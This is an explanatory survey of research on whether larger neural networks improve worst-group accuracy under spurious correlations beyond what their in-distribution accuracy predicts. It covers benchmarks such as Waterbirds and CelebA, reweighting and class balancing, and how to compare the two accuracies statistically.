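# Do larger models gain more worst-group accuracy than their in-distribution accuracy predicts?

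## Spurious correlations, worst-group accuracy and the question about model size

In machine learning, a spurious correlation is a pattern that goes with the correct label in the training data but does not determine it. For example, a network trained to recognise animals may rely on the scenery behind them, which works as long as the scenery is typical. Ordinary test data come from the same source as the training data, so the pattern holds there too and the network scores well. Its errors are concentrated in the few cases where the pattern fails. Researchers therefore divide the test data into groups and report the accuracy on the worst one. Larger pretrained networks often do better than smaller ones on this measure, but they also do better on ordinary test data. The question is whether they gain more on the worst group than their gain in ordinary accuracy predicts.

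### Waterbirds

The standard example is Waterbirds, an image dataset in which the task is to tell waterbirds (such as gulls, pelicans and mallards) from landbirds. Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, built it by cutting birds out of photographs and pasting each one onto a background of water (ocean or lake) or land (bamboo or broadleaf forest). In the training set, 95% of the waterbirds are on water and 95% of the landbirds are on land. Bird type and background together make four groups, and the smallest, waterbirds on land, has only 56 of the 4,795 training images.

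A classifier that uses only the background is right on 95% of new images with the same mix as the training set, but wrong on every image of a waterbird on land. Real networks show a less extreme version of this pattern. Those that Sagawa and colleagues trained in the usual way were highly accurate on average but far less accurate on their worst group.

Why should waterbirds on land be so hard? Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Change is Hard*, offer a useful decomposition. They treat an input $x$ as a combination of core features $x_{core}$, which carry the label, and attributes $a$, such as the background. Bayes' theorem then splits the probability of a label $y$ into three factors:

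$$P(y \mid x) = \frac{P(x_{core} \mid y)}{P(x_{core})} \cdot \frac{P(a \mid y, x_{core})}{P(a \mid x_{core})} \cdot P(y)$$

The leftmost factor is the evidence from the bird itself, the middle one is the evidence from the background, and $P(y)$ is how common the class is. The Waterbirds training set gives rough values for the last two. A land background is 19 times as likely behind a landbird as behind a waterbird (95% against 5%), and there are about 3.3 landbirds for every waterbird. Together, these make the odds roughly 63 to 1 against "waterbird" for any picture with a forest in it, before considering the bird's appearance. For a picture with a water background, the odds against "landbird" are less than 6 to 1, because landbirds are more common. A network need not reproduce these odds exactly, but one that has learned the training statistics needs very strong evidence from the beak and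 feet to classify a gull in a bamboo forest correctly.

### Definitions

The bird's shape is a core feature, meaning a property of the input that determines the label. The background is a spurious feature: it goes with the label in the training data but does not determine it. A group is usually the set of all examples that share a label and a value of the spurious feature, and minority groups are the rare ones where the correlation fails. Worst-group accuracy is the lowest test accuracy over all groups. In-distribution accuracy is accuracy on held-out data with the training mix of groups. If $acc_g$ is the test accuracy on group $g$ and $w_g$ is that group's share of the training data, then

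$$\text{worst-group accuracy} = \min_g \, acc_g, \qquad \text{in-distribution accuracy} = \sum_g w_g \, acc_g$$

Waterbirds on land make up about 1% of the training set, so accuracy on them could rise from 0 to 100% while changing in-distribution accuracy by only about one point. If the two accuracies rise together across many networks, that is therefore an empirical fact about how networks learn, not a result of arithmetic alone.

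Standard training, or empirical risk minimisation (ERM), means choosing the network's parameters to minimise the average loss over the training examples. The loss is a penalty that grows as the network gives the correct label a lower probability. Standard training does not use group labels, which are often unavailable. LaBonte, Hill and colleagues (2024) point out in *The Group Robustness is in the Details* that collecting them can be expensive or raise privacy problems.

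*Spurious Correlations in Machine Learning* (Ye, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) explains that the training objective does not refer to the spurious feature, so training favours that feature whenever it correlates strongly with the label and is easier to learn than the core feature. In Waterbirds, the background matches the label in 95% of training images. A network with enough parameters can fit the remaining 240 or so one at a time without learning anything general about birds. Sagawa and colleagues found that their networks classified nearly every training image correctly, including those in the worst group, but still did badly on new images from that group. This failure to generalise gives some reason to fear that extra parameters would make things worse. LaBonte and colleagues describe conflicting results, with some work finding that larger networks hurt the minority groups and some finding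 the opposite.

Most of the networks at issue are pretrained. Their developers train them on a large general collection, such as the labelled photographs of ImageNet or a corpus of books and Wikipedia text, and researchers then continue the training on the benchmark itself, which is called fine-tuning. The pretrained network, or backbone, turns an input into features, a list of numbers that describe it, and the last layer turns those features into a prediction. Model size is the number of parameters, which one can increase by adding layers (depth), putting more units in each layer (width), or both. Pham, Chan and colleagues (2021) varied depth and width in *The Effect of Model Size on Worst-Group Generalization*. Their image networks included the ResNet family, whose members range from 18 to 152 layers.

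### The other benchmarks

CelebA is a set of celebrity photographs, 162,770 of them for training, and the task is to predict whether the person is blond. Gender is the spurious feature, since 94% of the images labeled "blond" show women. Blond men are the smallest group, at under 1% of the training data.

Two of the benchmarks consist of text. MultiNLI contains pairs of sentences, and the classifier must decide whether the second follows from the first, contradicts it, or does neither. Crowd workers often wrote contradictions using words such as "never" or "nobody", so the spurious feature is whether a negation word is present. Combining the three labels with the presence or absence of a negation word gives six groups.

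CivilComments is a dataset of online comments that a classifier must label toxic or non-toxic. Toxic comments mention a demographic identity (male, female, LGBT, black, white, Christian, Muslim or another religion) more often than non-toxic ones do. Two versions are in use, and their scores are not comparable. *On Feature Learning in the Presence of Spurious Correlations* (Izmailov, Kirichenko and colleagues, 2022) merges the eight identities into a single yes-or-no feature, which yields four groups when combined with the toxicity label. The benchmark collection *WILDS* (2020) keeps the identities as eight overlapping groups.

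The text datasets may not test quite the same thing as Waterbirds. Yang and colleagues use "spurious correlation" only for cases where an attribute is far more probable given the label than it is overall. They put Waterbirds and CelebA in this category, but classify MultiNLI and CivilComments under attribute imbalance, where some attribute values are rare. They kept the eight identities in CivilComments separate. A network could improve on a rare group of this sort by handling unusual inputs better, without giving up any shortcut.

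The remaining two benchmarks differ from Waterbirds in their groups and scoring. In FMoW (Functional Map of the World), the task is to classify satellite images into 62 types of building or land use. Its groups are geographical regions (Africa, the Americas, Asia, Europe and Oceania) rather than pairs of label and region, so worst-group accuracy is accuracy on the region where the classifier does worst. In the version that *WILDS* introduced, the training images date from before 2013 and the test images from 2016 or later, which adds a shift in time to the imbalance between regions. The aim is a classifier that also works in regions with few images, and as Izmailov and colleagues observe, this does not mean it should ignore the region.

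CXR-14 is a collection of 112,120 chest X-rays, and the task is to detect pneumothorax, a collapsed lung. In *Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging*, Oakden-Rayner, Carneiro and colleagues (2019) examined one network's errors and found that the cases it missed were very often patients without a chest drain, the usual treatment. About 80% of the pneumothorax images in the test set show a drain. A network can therefore use the drain as a signal for the disease, but only in patients whom a doctor has already diagnosed. Untreated patients, for whom a missed diagnosis can be fatal, are the minority.

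The score on CXR-14 is an AUC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) rather than an accuracy, because about 95% of the training images show no pneumothorax and a classifier that always answered "healthy" would have very high accuracy. An AUC is the probability that the classifier ranks a randomly chosen sick patient above a randomly chosen healthy one, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Izmailov and colleagues compute one AUC for healthy patients against sick patients with a drain and another for healthy patients against sick patients without one, and report the lower of the two. They also note that the data seem to contain no healthy patients with a drain. Using the drain as a cue therefore need not worsen performance on the other groups, whereas using the background on Waterbirds always does.

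### Two explanations for a better worst-group score

Suppose a larger network classifies waterbirds on land more accurately than a smaller one. One explanation is general improvement, where the larger network distinguishes birds more reliably against any background and its accuracy rises on every group, including the worst. The other is reduced reliance, where the larger network depends less on the background, so its worst-group accuracy rises by more than its overall improvement would predict.

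The case for general improvement draws on work about other kinds of shift between training and test data. *Accuracy on the Line* (Miller, Taori and colleagues, 2021) compared thousands of models on ordinary and shifted test sets. For many shifts, a model's ordinary accuracy closely predicted its shifted accuracy, whatever its architecture or size. Most of the shifts were milder, such as new photographs collected in the same way as the originals. The comparison included FMoW with its worst region but not Waterbirds, and groups in which the main shortcut leads to the wrong answer may behave differently.

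There is a plausible mechanism by which larger models might rely less on spurious correlations. *An Empirical Study on Robustness to Spurious Correlations using Pre-trained Language Models* (Tu, Lalwani and colleagues, 2020) traced the advantage of pretrained language models to the few training examples that contradict the correlation. The pretrained models generalised from these examples, and where such examples were scarce, the models did no better than those trained from scratch. A larger network might likewise learn more from the same 56 waterbirds on land, but that is an extrapolation from pretraining to size. *Are Vision Transformers Robust to Spurious Correlations?* (2022), which studies a newer type of image network, also attributes improved robustness to large-scale pretraining rather than size. Pham and colleagues do make the claim about size. They describe larger pretrained models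 as often "less susceptible to spurious correlation" because worst-group error falls as the models grow. But general improvement would also lower worst-group error, so this result doesn't show whether larger models rely less on the correlation.

Comparing a large network with others of the same in-distribution accuracy could show whether it does better on the worst group than that accuracy predicts. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a small network scores 95% in-distribution and 60% on the worst group, and a large one scores 97% and 70%. To interpret the ten-point gain, we need to know how other networks that reach 97% do on the worst group, including small ones with a better architecture or training recipe. If they also score about 70%, size has added nothing beyond what in-distribution accuracy predicts. If they cluster around 65%, the large network has a surplus of about five points.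 *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification* (2020) introduced the term effective robustness for this kind of surplus over a baseline, which in practice comes from a line fitted through many models. The surplus can also be negative, meaning the larger network does worse on the worst group than its in-distribution accuracy predicts. A positive surplus would not prove that the extra parameters were responsible, because larger networks often come with more pretraining data as well.

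The answer affects how developers should choose a model. If larger models gain worst-group accuracy only because they are more accurate overall, a developer with no group labels can rank the candidates on an ordinary validation set and take the best. A small network that matches a large one on that set would do equally well on the minority group and cost less to run. Miller and colleagues recommend choosing by ordinary accuracy for shifts where in-distribution accuracy predicts out-of-distribution accuracy. If larger networks also rely less on spurious features, the larger of two equally accurate networks would do better on minority groups such as untreated patients or gulls in forests, and the validation score would not show the difference.

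Even if models improve generally, the best one available can still have poor worst-group accuracy. In *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (2026), models tuned by ordinary validation accuracy depended heavily on the spurious feature and did badly on minority groups. This result shows the level of worst-group accuracy that tuning this way produced, but it does not settle whether a larger network with the same validation accuracy would have done better.

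## How worst-group accuracy changes as models grow

Early evidence suggested that larger networks do better on average but worse on the worst group. In *An investigation of why overparameterization exacerbates spurious correlations*, Sagawa, Raghunathan and colleagues (2020) found this with models of increasing size trained on CelebA and Waterbirds. An overparameterised model is larger than it needs to be to classify every training example correctly. The interpolation threshold is the size at which training accuracy first reaches 100%, and a model beyond it is said to interpolate the data.

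### Larger models with upweighted minority groups

The models in that experiment did not use standard training. Sagawa and colleagues gave each example a weight equal to one over its group's share of the training set, so that all four groups counted equally in the total loss:

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \frac{1}{\hat p_{g_i}}\,\ell(w; x_i, y_i)$$

Here $\ell$ is the loss of a model with parameters $w$ on example $i$, and $\hat p_{g_i}$ is the share of training examples in that example's group. On Waterbirds, a waterbird on land gets a weight of about 86 and a landbird on land gets about 1.4. The method needs group labels during training.

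Sagawa and colleagues varied model size differently on each dataset. On CelebA, they trained a ten-layer ResNet and raised its width setting from 1 to 96. On Waterbirds, they passed every image through a fixed, pretrained ResNet-18, computed between 1 and 10,000 random combinations of its features, and fitted a logistic regression to those. Larger Waterbirds models therefore had more parameters but relied on the same pretrained features.

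On CelebA, the narrowest network had a worst-group accuracy of 74.4%, while networks wide enough to interpolate the training data scored below 40%. On Waterbirds, the best worst-group accuracy was 73.4%, from a model with 90 random features, which still misclassified 17.7% of its worst training group. No interpolating model exceeded 57.6%. Average test accuracy rose with size on both datasets.

### The memorisation account

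The large models fitted every training image of a waterbird on land but failed on new ones, which Sagawa and colleagues call memorising. Their explanation is that training favours the solution that memorises the fewest examples. A model that relies on the background has to memorise only the exceptions, such as waterbirds on land, while a model that relies on the bird has to memorise every image in which the bird is hard to recognise, and those occur in all four groups. When exceptions are rare, relying on the background therefore requires less memorisation.

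They proved a version of this for a linear classifier with one core feature, one spurious feature and a large number of pure noise features. With enough noise features, every training example has its own nearly unique noise pattern, and the classifier can correct one example by putting weight on that pattern without disturbing the others. Logistic regression on data that it can separate perfectly converges, up to scale, to the smallest set of weights that classifies everything with some margin:

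$$\min_w \|w\|^2 \quad \text{subject to} \quad y_i\,(w \cdot x_i) \ge 1 \ \text{ for every } i$$

Each memorised example makes $\|w\|^2$ larger. Sagawa and colleagues showed that some classifier that ignores the core feature satisfies the upper bound below, while every classifier that ignores the spurious feature satisfies the lower bound:

$$\|w_{\text{spurious}}\|^2 \le \gamma_1^2 + \frac{\gamma_2\, n_{\min}}{\sigma^2_{\text{noise}}}, \qquad \|w_{\text{core}}\|^2 \ge \frac{\gamma_3\, n}{\sigma^2_{\text{noise}}}$$

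The $\gamma$s are positive constants, $n_{\min}$ is the number of exceptions and $n$ is the size of the whole training set. On Waterbirds, $n_{\min}$ is about 240 and $n$ is 4,795.

This also explains why the weights stop working. Once a logistic regression can separate the training data, it converges to the same classifier with or without them. Weights matter while the model is too small to classify all the training data correctly, or before training has converged. *Why Loss Re-weighting Works If You Stop Early* (2026) models this early phase of training in overparameterised networks. *Thumb on the Scale* (Stromberg, Thrampoulidis and Sankar, 2025) studies models whose size is roughly in proportion to their data, and which often cannot separate it. It finds that weighting still works for these models if the weights take the model's relative size into account.

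The account applies only when the majority groups are much larger than the minority groups and the spurious feature is more informative than the core feature. Sagawa and colleagues varied both conditions in simulations with 3,000 training points. With 90% of the points in the majority groups and a spurious signal much cleaner than the core signal, the best small model reached a worst-group accuracy of 71.5%, while large models levelled off at about 45%. With groups of equal size, the large models beat every small one. Small models also lost their advantage when the spurious signal was noisier than the core signal, and when the researchers replaced the spurious feature with noise.

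I put more weight on the simulations than on the theorem. The theorem guarantees a worst-group error of at least two thirds for large models, but it assumes 2,000 majority examples for every minority example, and Waterbirds has about 19. According to the paper, a network might also prefer a spurious feature for other reasons, such as the core feature being more complex rather than noisier.

### Pretrained networks under standard training

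Most developers have no group labels and so cannot upweight the minority groups. In an appendix, Sagawa and colleagues repeated their experiments with standard training, and the harm from size disappeared because the small models now did as badly as the large ones. Worst-group accuracy was under 50% on CelebA and about 56% on Waterbirds at every size, while average accuracy kept improving, up to 95.4% and 95.8% respectively. *How does overparametrization affect performance on minority groups?* (2022) gives some theoretical support. In its model with two groups and random features, extra parameters under standard training either reduce the minority group's error or leave it no worse.

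Pham and colleagues then ran the broader experiment, using standard training for every model until training accuracy was at or near 100%. For depth, they compared ResNets and several sizes of VGG, an older family of image networks. For width, they compared ResNet-18 at a quarter, half, three quarters and all of its normal width, and versions of MobileNet, a family designed for small devices. They varied both depth and width in BERT, a text network, on MultiNLI. They also trained ResNet and BERT series from random starting weights.

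Going from a pretrained ResNet-18 to a pretrained ResNet-152 cut worst-group error on Waterbirds by about 18 points. Worst-group error on Waterbirds also fell with size in the other pretrained families, and it fell steadily on MultiNLI as pretrained BERTs grew. On CelebA, size made no significant difference to predicting blond hair or to predicting lipstick, where earrings are the spurious cue. Larger networks trained from scratch did no better or worse than smaller ones on any dataset.

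In *the effects of scale on worst-group performance*, the blogger kylrth repeated Pham and colleagues' comparison of pretrained ResNets, averaging over 11 training runs. Worst-group accuracy was slightly related to model size on Waterbirds and had no consistent relationship with it on CelebA. kylrth suspected that the training settings were a poor match for a dataset as large as CelebA. This is a reasonable concern about the original comparison too, since Pham and colleagues used the same settings for every model in a series.

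These gains start from a low worst-group accuracy. Pham and colleagues report 39.5% on Waterbirds for their standard training, compared with 84.6% for a method that uses group labels to minimise the worst group's loss. They recommend that method wherever group labels exist, and larger pretrained models where they don't.

### Class balancing

LaBonte and colleagues suspected that something else was holding the larger models back. Minority groups often sit inside a minority class. CelebA has 5.7 non-blond people for every blond one, CivilComments has 7.9 non-toxic comments for every toxic one, and Waterbirds has 3.3 landbirds for every waterbird. (MultiNLI has equal classes to begin with.) Balancing the classes needs only the ordinary labels, so it is available to a developer who knows nothing about groups. They compared three ways to do it:

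- Subsetting discards examples at random from the larger class, once, before training, until the classes are the same size.
- Upsampling keeps all the data but picks a class at random first and then an example from that class. On CelebA, a given blond photograph comes up 5.7 times as often as a given non-blond one.
- Upweighting leaves the sampling alone and multiplies the loss on the smaller class by the same ratio. In expectation it is equivalent to upsampling.

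LaBonte and colleagues trained a ConvNeXt-V2 (a more recent convolutional network) on images and a BERT on text, both for much longer than it takes to get good average accuracy. On CelebA and CivilComments, upsampling and upweighting suffered what they call catastrophic collapse: worst-group accuracy fell during training until it was no better than without balancing. They attribute this to overfitting. CelebA has only 1,387 blond men, and both methods make the network revisit or emphasise each of them so heavily that it fits those particular photographs without learning what blond men have in common. Well-tuned early stopping seems to prevent the collapse.

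Subsetting avoids this, but it can remove examples that matter. On CelebA, it discards only images of non-blond people, a class with nearly equal numbers of men and women, so blond men go from 0.9% of the training data to 2.9%. On Waterbirds, however, the larger class contains a minority group, the 184 landbirds on water. Subsetting leaves about 56 of them, and worst-group accuracy drops. The proposed mixture, which discards part of the larger class and upsamples the rest, did best on Waterbirds (81.1%) and CivilComments (77.6%), while plain subsetting did best on CelebA (74.1%).

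They then varied size, using six ConvNeXt-V2 networks and five BERTs with 3.4 million to about 100 million parameters. With a suitable balancing method, worst-group accuracy generally rose with size, by up to 12 points for models that interpolated and up to 40 points for models that did not. Without balancing, or with an unsuitable method, the trend was flat or negative, and it was worst on CivilComments. Even with suitable balancing, accuracy on CivilComments fell slightly beyond the interpolation threshold, while accuracy on Waterbirds and CelebA kept improving well past it. No BERT interpolated MultiNLI, and worst-group accuracy on that dataset rose greatly with size.

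Worst-group accuracy can improve with model size without class balancing, as it did on MultiNLI and in Pham and colleagues' earlier work on Waterbirds. When LaBonte and colleagues repeated the ResNet series with balanced classes, the trend on Waterbirds became much more favourable. On CelebA, balancing raised worst-group accuracy at every size but left the trend as flat as before. The family of network also matters, since ConvNeXt-V2 did improve with size on CelebA, and LaBonte and colleagues found consistent scaling trends for the Swin Transformer, an image network of a different design.

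### How the results fit together

The studies disagree much less than their main results suggest. In the 2020 study, group weights gave small models an advantage, which larger models lost once they could fit all the training data. On Waterbirds, models that fit the training data perfectly reached at most 57.6% worst-group accuracy with group weights, about the same as standard training gave at any size. Pham and colleagues never used group weights, so their small models did not have this advantage.

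Upsampling a class is a cruder form of the same intervention, and it fails in a similar way when a large network trains for a long time. Removing data is different because it changes what the network can memorise. Sagawa and colleagues also found that larger models did better, both on average and on the worst group, when they cut every group to the size of the smallest. A wide CelebA network trained on 3.4% of the data reached a worst-group accuracy of 84.9%, about ten points above the best small network trained on all the data with reweighting.

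A bigger pretrained ResNet helps on Waterbirds, although thousands of extra random features did not. I think the most natural explanation is that the larger backbone learned better features in pretraining. If it represents beaks and feet more cleanly, fewer images are hard to classify from the bird itself, and the model gains less by relying on the background. This would also explain why networks trained from scratch did not improve with size. LaBonte and colleagues offer a related guess about why Waterbirds and CelebA keep improving after interpolation, which is that the balance between core and spurious signal may be favourable there, but they leave the matter open.

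Cleaner bird features would raise accuracy on every group, so a plot of worst-group accuracy against parameter count cannot separate general improvement from reduced reliance on the background.

### Learning rate and newer models

The learning rate, which sets how far each training step moves the parameters, can change the apparent effect of model size. Barsbey, Prieto and colleagues (2025), in *Large Learning Rates Simultaneously Achieve Robustness to Spurious Correlations and Compressibility*, trained several networks at a range of learning rates on small artificial datasets. In Colored MNIST, the task is to recognise a handwritten digit whose colour matches the label in 97.5% of training images. Double MNIST replaces the colour with a second, brighter digit. The test sets break the correlation, and the scores are overall accuracies on them, not worst-group accuracies. The table gives each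 network's lowest and highest accuracy across learning rates.

| Network | Colored MNIST | Double MNIST |
|---|---|---|
| Fully connected, two hidden layers | 72.7–76.1% | 69.3–72.5% |
| ResNet-18 | 68.3–91.5% | 85.4–95.6% |
| ResNet-50 | 55.7–86.4% | 42.0–95.7% |
| Wide ResNet-101 | 61.6–85.3% | 43.1–96.1% |

On Double MNIST, the three ResNets are within a point of each other at their best learning rates and more than 40 points apart at their worst. Using one poor learning rate for all three would make larger networks look much worse, while tuning each network would make size appear not to matter. Barsbey and colleagues suggest that large learning rates make the network's outputs grow quickly, so it gets the exceptions wrong with high confidence. The loss on those few examples would then dominate the update, which works like upweighting them without any group labels.

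Pham and colleagues and LaBonte and colleagues both held the learning rate fixed within each series on a given dataset. I don't think this overturns their results, because worst-group accuracy varies more with learning rate in networks that did not start from pretrained weights. For a pretrained Swin Transformer on CelebA, Barsbey and colleagues report worst-group accuracies between 40.9% and 48.2% across learning rates. That spread of about seven points is still more than half the largest gain that LaBonte and colleagues found for interpolating models.

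More recent backbones continue the upward trend on Waterbirds. Rammohan, Ha and Vondrick (2026), in *$A^2$*, trained only a linear classifier on top of DINOv2, a family of vision transformers that learn from unlabelled images. Worst-group accuracy rose from 72.7% with the smallest backbone (21 million parameters) to 92.8% with the largest (1.1 billion). However, larger networks put a smaller share of their attention on the bird. In DINOv3, a successor family, the smallest network put 76.7% of its last-layer attention inside the box around the bird, compared with 57.7% for a network 320 times its size.

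Rammohan and colleagues then used one network's attention to choose which parts of the image to crop and another network to turn the crops into features. Performance fell as the cropping network grew and mostly rose as the feature network grew. For this family at least, the gain from size seems to come from richer features rather than closer attention to the bird.

Larger models gain less worst-group accuracy when a method already reduces their reliance on the background. *Birds of a Feather Flock Together* (2026) applies such a method to CLIP, which learns from images paired with captions, on a version of Waterbirds where every training image shows a bird on its usual background. Worst-group accuracy rose from 90.6% with the smallest backbone to 94.0% with the largest, and average accuracy also rose by 3.4 points.

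Very large language models show no clear benefit from size, although the evidence is thinner and does not use worst-group accuracy. *Chunky Post-Training* (2026) examines the Tülu 3 models, which have 8, 70 and 405 billion parameters and were fine-tuned on the same data. All three picked up accidental patterns from those data, such as giving shorter answers in Malay and Indonesian. The smallest model overfitted most consistently, but there was no obvious trend with scale.

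### Average accuracy in the size experiments

Calculating effective robustness, the worst-group accuracy a model has beyond what its in-distribution accuracy predicts, requires each model's in-distribution accuracy. The main size experiments mostly do not report this in usable form. Pham and colleagues plot average test error next to worst-group error but do not tabulate the average error. LaBonte and colleagues plot average accuracy by size in an appendix, but on the training data, where it climbs towards 100% as models start to interpolate, so it cannot stand in for held-out accuracy. A study of many architectures, such as the one by Izmailov and colleagues, gives more data points than a single size series.

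Sagawa and colleagues report a few pairs of average and worst-group accuracies. Under standard training, average accuracy rose with model size while worst-group accuracy stayed poor, so larger models gained less worst-group accuracy than their average accuracy would predict. On CelebA, a small network trained with group weights and a wide network trained on balanced data had almost the same average accuracy (88.7% and 88.9%) and worst-group accuracies of 74.4% and 84.9%. Worst-group accuracy can therefore vary by about ten points at nearly the same average, but these two models differ in training data and method as well as in size.

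Rammohan and colleagues report that, from the smallest DINOv2 backbone to the largest, test accuracy on Waterbirds rose about 9 points, from 88.7% to 97.8%, while worst-group accuracy rose about 20. Worst-group performance seems to improve more with size when measured in points, but less when measured by the proportional drop in errors. The average error rate fell to about a fifth (11.3% to 2.2%), and the worst-group error rate only to about a quarter (27.3% to 7.2%). The paper labels its test accuracy as out-of-distribution, so it may not be the in-distribution figure that the comparison requires.

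## Choosing the accuracies to compare

In papers on spurious correlations, "average accuracy" can mean several things. On Waterbirds, the choice of definition can change the same network's score by more than ten points, because the test set has a different mix of groups from the training set.

### Which in-distribution accuracy

Sagawa and colleagues deliberately gave the training and test sets different mixes. With the training mix, a test set of 5,794 images would hold only about 68 waterbirds on land, too few to measure accuracy on them well. So they put half of the test landbirds and half of the test waterbirds on each background, which they could do only because they were making the images themselves. The counts below are from *Mind the GAP* (2024). The accuracies are hypothetical values for a network with standard training.

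| Group | Training images | Share of training set | Test images | Share of test set | Accuracy (invented) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Landbird on land | 3,498 | 73.0% | 2,255 | 38.9% | 99% |
| Landbird on water | 184 | 3.8% | 2,255 | 38.9% | 80% |
| Waterbird on land | 56 | 1.2% | 642 | 11.1% | 60% |
| Waterbird on water | 1,057 | 22.0% | 642 | 11.1% | 95% |

Weighting the four accuracies by training share gives an in-distribution accuracy of 96.9%. This estimates the accuracy a developer without group labels would measure on held-out images from the same source as the training data. It is the figure to use because the question is how much of the worst-group gain it predicts. Sagawa and colleagues, Izmailov and colleagues, and LaBonte and colleagues all report it for Waterbirds, as does newer work such as *Mitigating Spurious Correlation via Distributionally Robust Learning with Hierarchical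 Ambiguity Sets* (2025).

Raw test accuracy, the fraction of test images that the network classifies correctly, is 86.8% for the same network. It measures how well the network does when half of all birds stand on the wrong background, which is true only in the benchmark. Raw test accuracy is already a measure of robustness, so a plot of worst-group accuracy against it compares two accuracies under distribution shift. The DINOv2 results from Rammohan and colleagues may have this problem. If they reported raw test accuracy, about 2 of the 9 points that DINOv2 gained with size came from the worst group's 20-point gain.

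Papers also report two balanced averages. Class-balanced accuracy is the mean of the accuracies on each class, which estimates how well a network would do if the classes were equally common. Group-balanced accuracy, which Yang and colleagues call adjusted accuracy, gives every group the same weight. On the Waterbirds test set the two are equal, at 83.5% for the imaginary network, because each class is split evenly between the backgrounds. The names papers use for these averages can be misleading. *UnLearning from Experience to Avoid Spurious Correlations* (2024) reports the unweighted mean over groups as average test accuracy, which in this example would be 13 points below the in-distribution accuracy.

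ImageNet accuracy measures how well the backbone classified general photographs before any fine-tuning. It can show whether better general-purpose vision goes with better worst-group accuracy, and it shares no test images with the worst group. But it does not measure how well the network learned to tell waterbirds from landbirds, and text networks have no ImageNet accuracy. It can also fail to reflect relevant differences in pretraining. For example, Izmailov and colleagues note that ImageNet-22k, which is larger than the usual ImageNet dataset, has many of the Waterbirds species among its classes.

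Reweighting corrects only the mix of groups. On FMoW, an average that weights regional accuracies by each region's share of the training data is still affected by the shift in time between training and test images. Measuring in-distribution accuracy on FMoW therefore requires held-out images from the training years.

### How much the two accuracies overlap

In-distribution accuracy is a weighted sum of group accuracies, including the worst group's, so part of any joint rise comes from the worst group's own gain. Waterbirds on land have a weight of 0.0117, so raising their accuracy from 20% to 90% adds 0.0117 × 70, or about 0.8 points, to in-distribution accuracy. Blond men in CelebA have a weight of 0.0085, and the same improvement adds about 0.6 points.

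If only the worst group's accuracy changed, worst-group accuracy would rise 86 points per point of in-distribution accuracy on Waterbirds and 117 on CelebA. If it rises by five or ten points per point across many networks, most of the change in in-distribution accuracy must come from the other groups.

The overlap is much larger for other averages. The table shows how many points each average gains when accuracy on the smallest training group rises from 20% to 90% and accuracy on all other groups stays the same.

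| Benchmark | Smallest training group | Training weights | Raw test set | Group-balanced |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | Waterbirds on land | 0.8 | 7.8 | 17.5 |
| CelebA | Blond men | 0.6 | 0.6 | 17.5 |
| MultiNLI | Entailment with a negation word | 0.5 | 0.5 | 11.7 |

Yang and colleagues plot adjusted accuracy against worst-group accuracy, find a positive linear relation, and call it consistent with earlier findings of "accuracy on the line". But on a benchmark with four groups, worst-group accuracy has a quarter of the weight in adjusted accuracy, so some of that relation follows from how adjusted accuracy is defined.

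Overlap also matters when the minority group is large. The main experiments of Liang, Mao and colleagues (2023), in *Accuracy on the Curve*, use a training mix of 90% majority and 10% minority and a test mix of 50% each:

$$\text{in-distribution} = 0.9\,acc_{maj} + 0.1\,acc_{min}, \qquad \text{shifted} = 0.5\,acc_{maj} + 0.5\,acc_{min}$$

If majority and minority accuracy were unrelated across models and varied equally, these two averages would still have a correlation of 0.78 simply because both are computed from the same two numbers. Liang and colleagues avoid this problem by also plotting minority accuracy directly against majority accuracy.

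The chest X-rays in CXR-14 are a less obvious case. Izmailov and colleagues report the AUC for all sick patients instead of mean accuracy. This AUC is exactly the average of the AUCs for sick patients with and without a chest drain, weighted by the number of each. The lower of those two AUCs is the worst-group score. In their validation set, 204 of the 504 sick images show no drain. If these images are the worst group, a ten-point gain in their AUC alone would raise the overall AUC by about four points.

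Even on Waterbirds, in-distribution accuracy is more closely tied to worst-group accuracy than the worst group's small weight suggests, because there are two minority groups. A network that stops relying on the background should also improve on landbirds on water, and the two groups together make up 5% of the training set. In the invented example, they account for 1.2 of the 3.1 points of in-distribution error. In-distribution accuracy therefore partly measures reliance on the background, especially among networks that make few errors on the majority groups. Repeating the comparison with accuracy on only the two majority groups on the horizontal axis would be a useful check.

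### Sampling error and the range of the data

Accuracy on a group of $n$ test images is a proportion, so its standard error is

$$\sqrt{\frac{acc\,(1-acc)}{n}}$$

CelebA has the smallest worst group of the three benchmarks in the table. *Mind the GAP* and *SAGE* (2026) both count 180 blond men among its 19,962 test images, so one photograph changes worst-group accuracy by more than half a point. Sagawa and colleagues report a worst-group accuracy of 47.8% for standard training on CelebA, with a standard error of 3.7 points, which gives a 95% interval of roughly 41% to 55%. The standard error is 1.9 points on Waterbirds, where the worst group has 642 test images, and 1.6 points on MultiNLI, where it has 886 test examples. Sagawa and colleagues made their own split of MultiNLI, with 30% of the data for testing, to measure the rare groups accurately. The standard errors of their average accuracies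 are only 0.1 to 0.2 points.

This formula works well for mid-range accuracies. When accuracy is near 100% on a small group, its interval can extend past 100%. The Wilson score interval, which the toolbox *meval* (2025) uses, avoids this.

Whether such errors matter depends on how much the networks differ in accuracy. *Reassessing the Validity of Spurious Correlations Benchmarks* (2024) reports that the Waterbirds results Yang and colleagues published for many training methods have a mean worst-group accuracy of 78.4%, with a standard deviation of 6.2 points. Test-set sampling gives a standard error of 1.6 points at that accuracy, so it accounts for only about 7% of the variance.

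CelebA is much worse. In the comparison of 78 networks by Izmailov and colleagues, the best performers have worst-group accuracies between 40% and 50%. If each had a true worst-group accuracy of 45% and was tested on a different set of 180 men, about four in five would fall in that range by chance. Mean accuracy, on the horizontal axis, also varies little. The network with the best worst-group accuracy (51%) has a mean accuracy of 95.45%, only 0.75 points below the 96.2% of a ConvNeXt XLarge. The probit scale, which stretches values near 100%, does not help because it stretches the noise along with the differences.

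The networks are all tested on the same 180 men, so part of the error is common to them and cancels in a comparison. Suppose one network gets 90 of the men right and another 81, a difference of five points. If the first network alone is right on 20 men and the second alone on 11, the standard error of the difference is 3.1 points. Treating the two scores as independent would give 5.3 points. *A comparison of approaches to improve worst-case predictive model performance* (2021), which studies predictions about patients, does something similar by resampling. It draws 1,000 bootstrap samples (random samples with replacement) from the test set and computes the difference between two models on each one.

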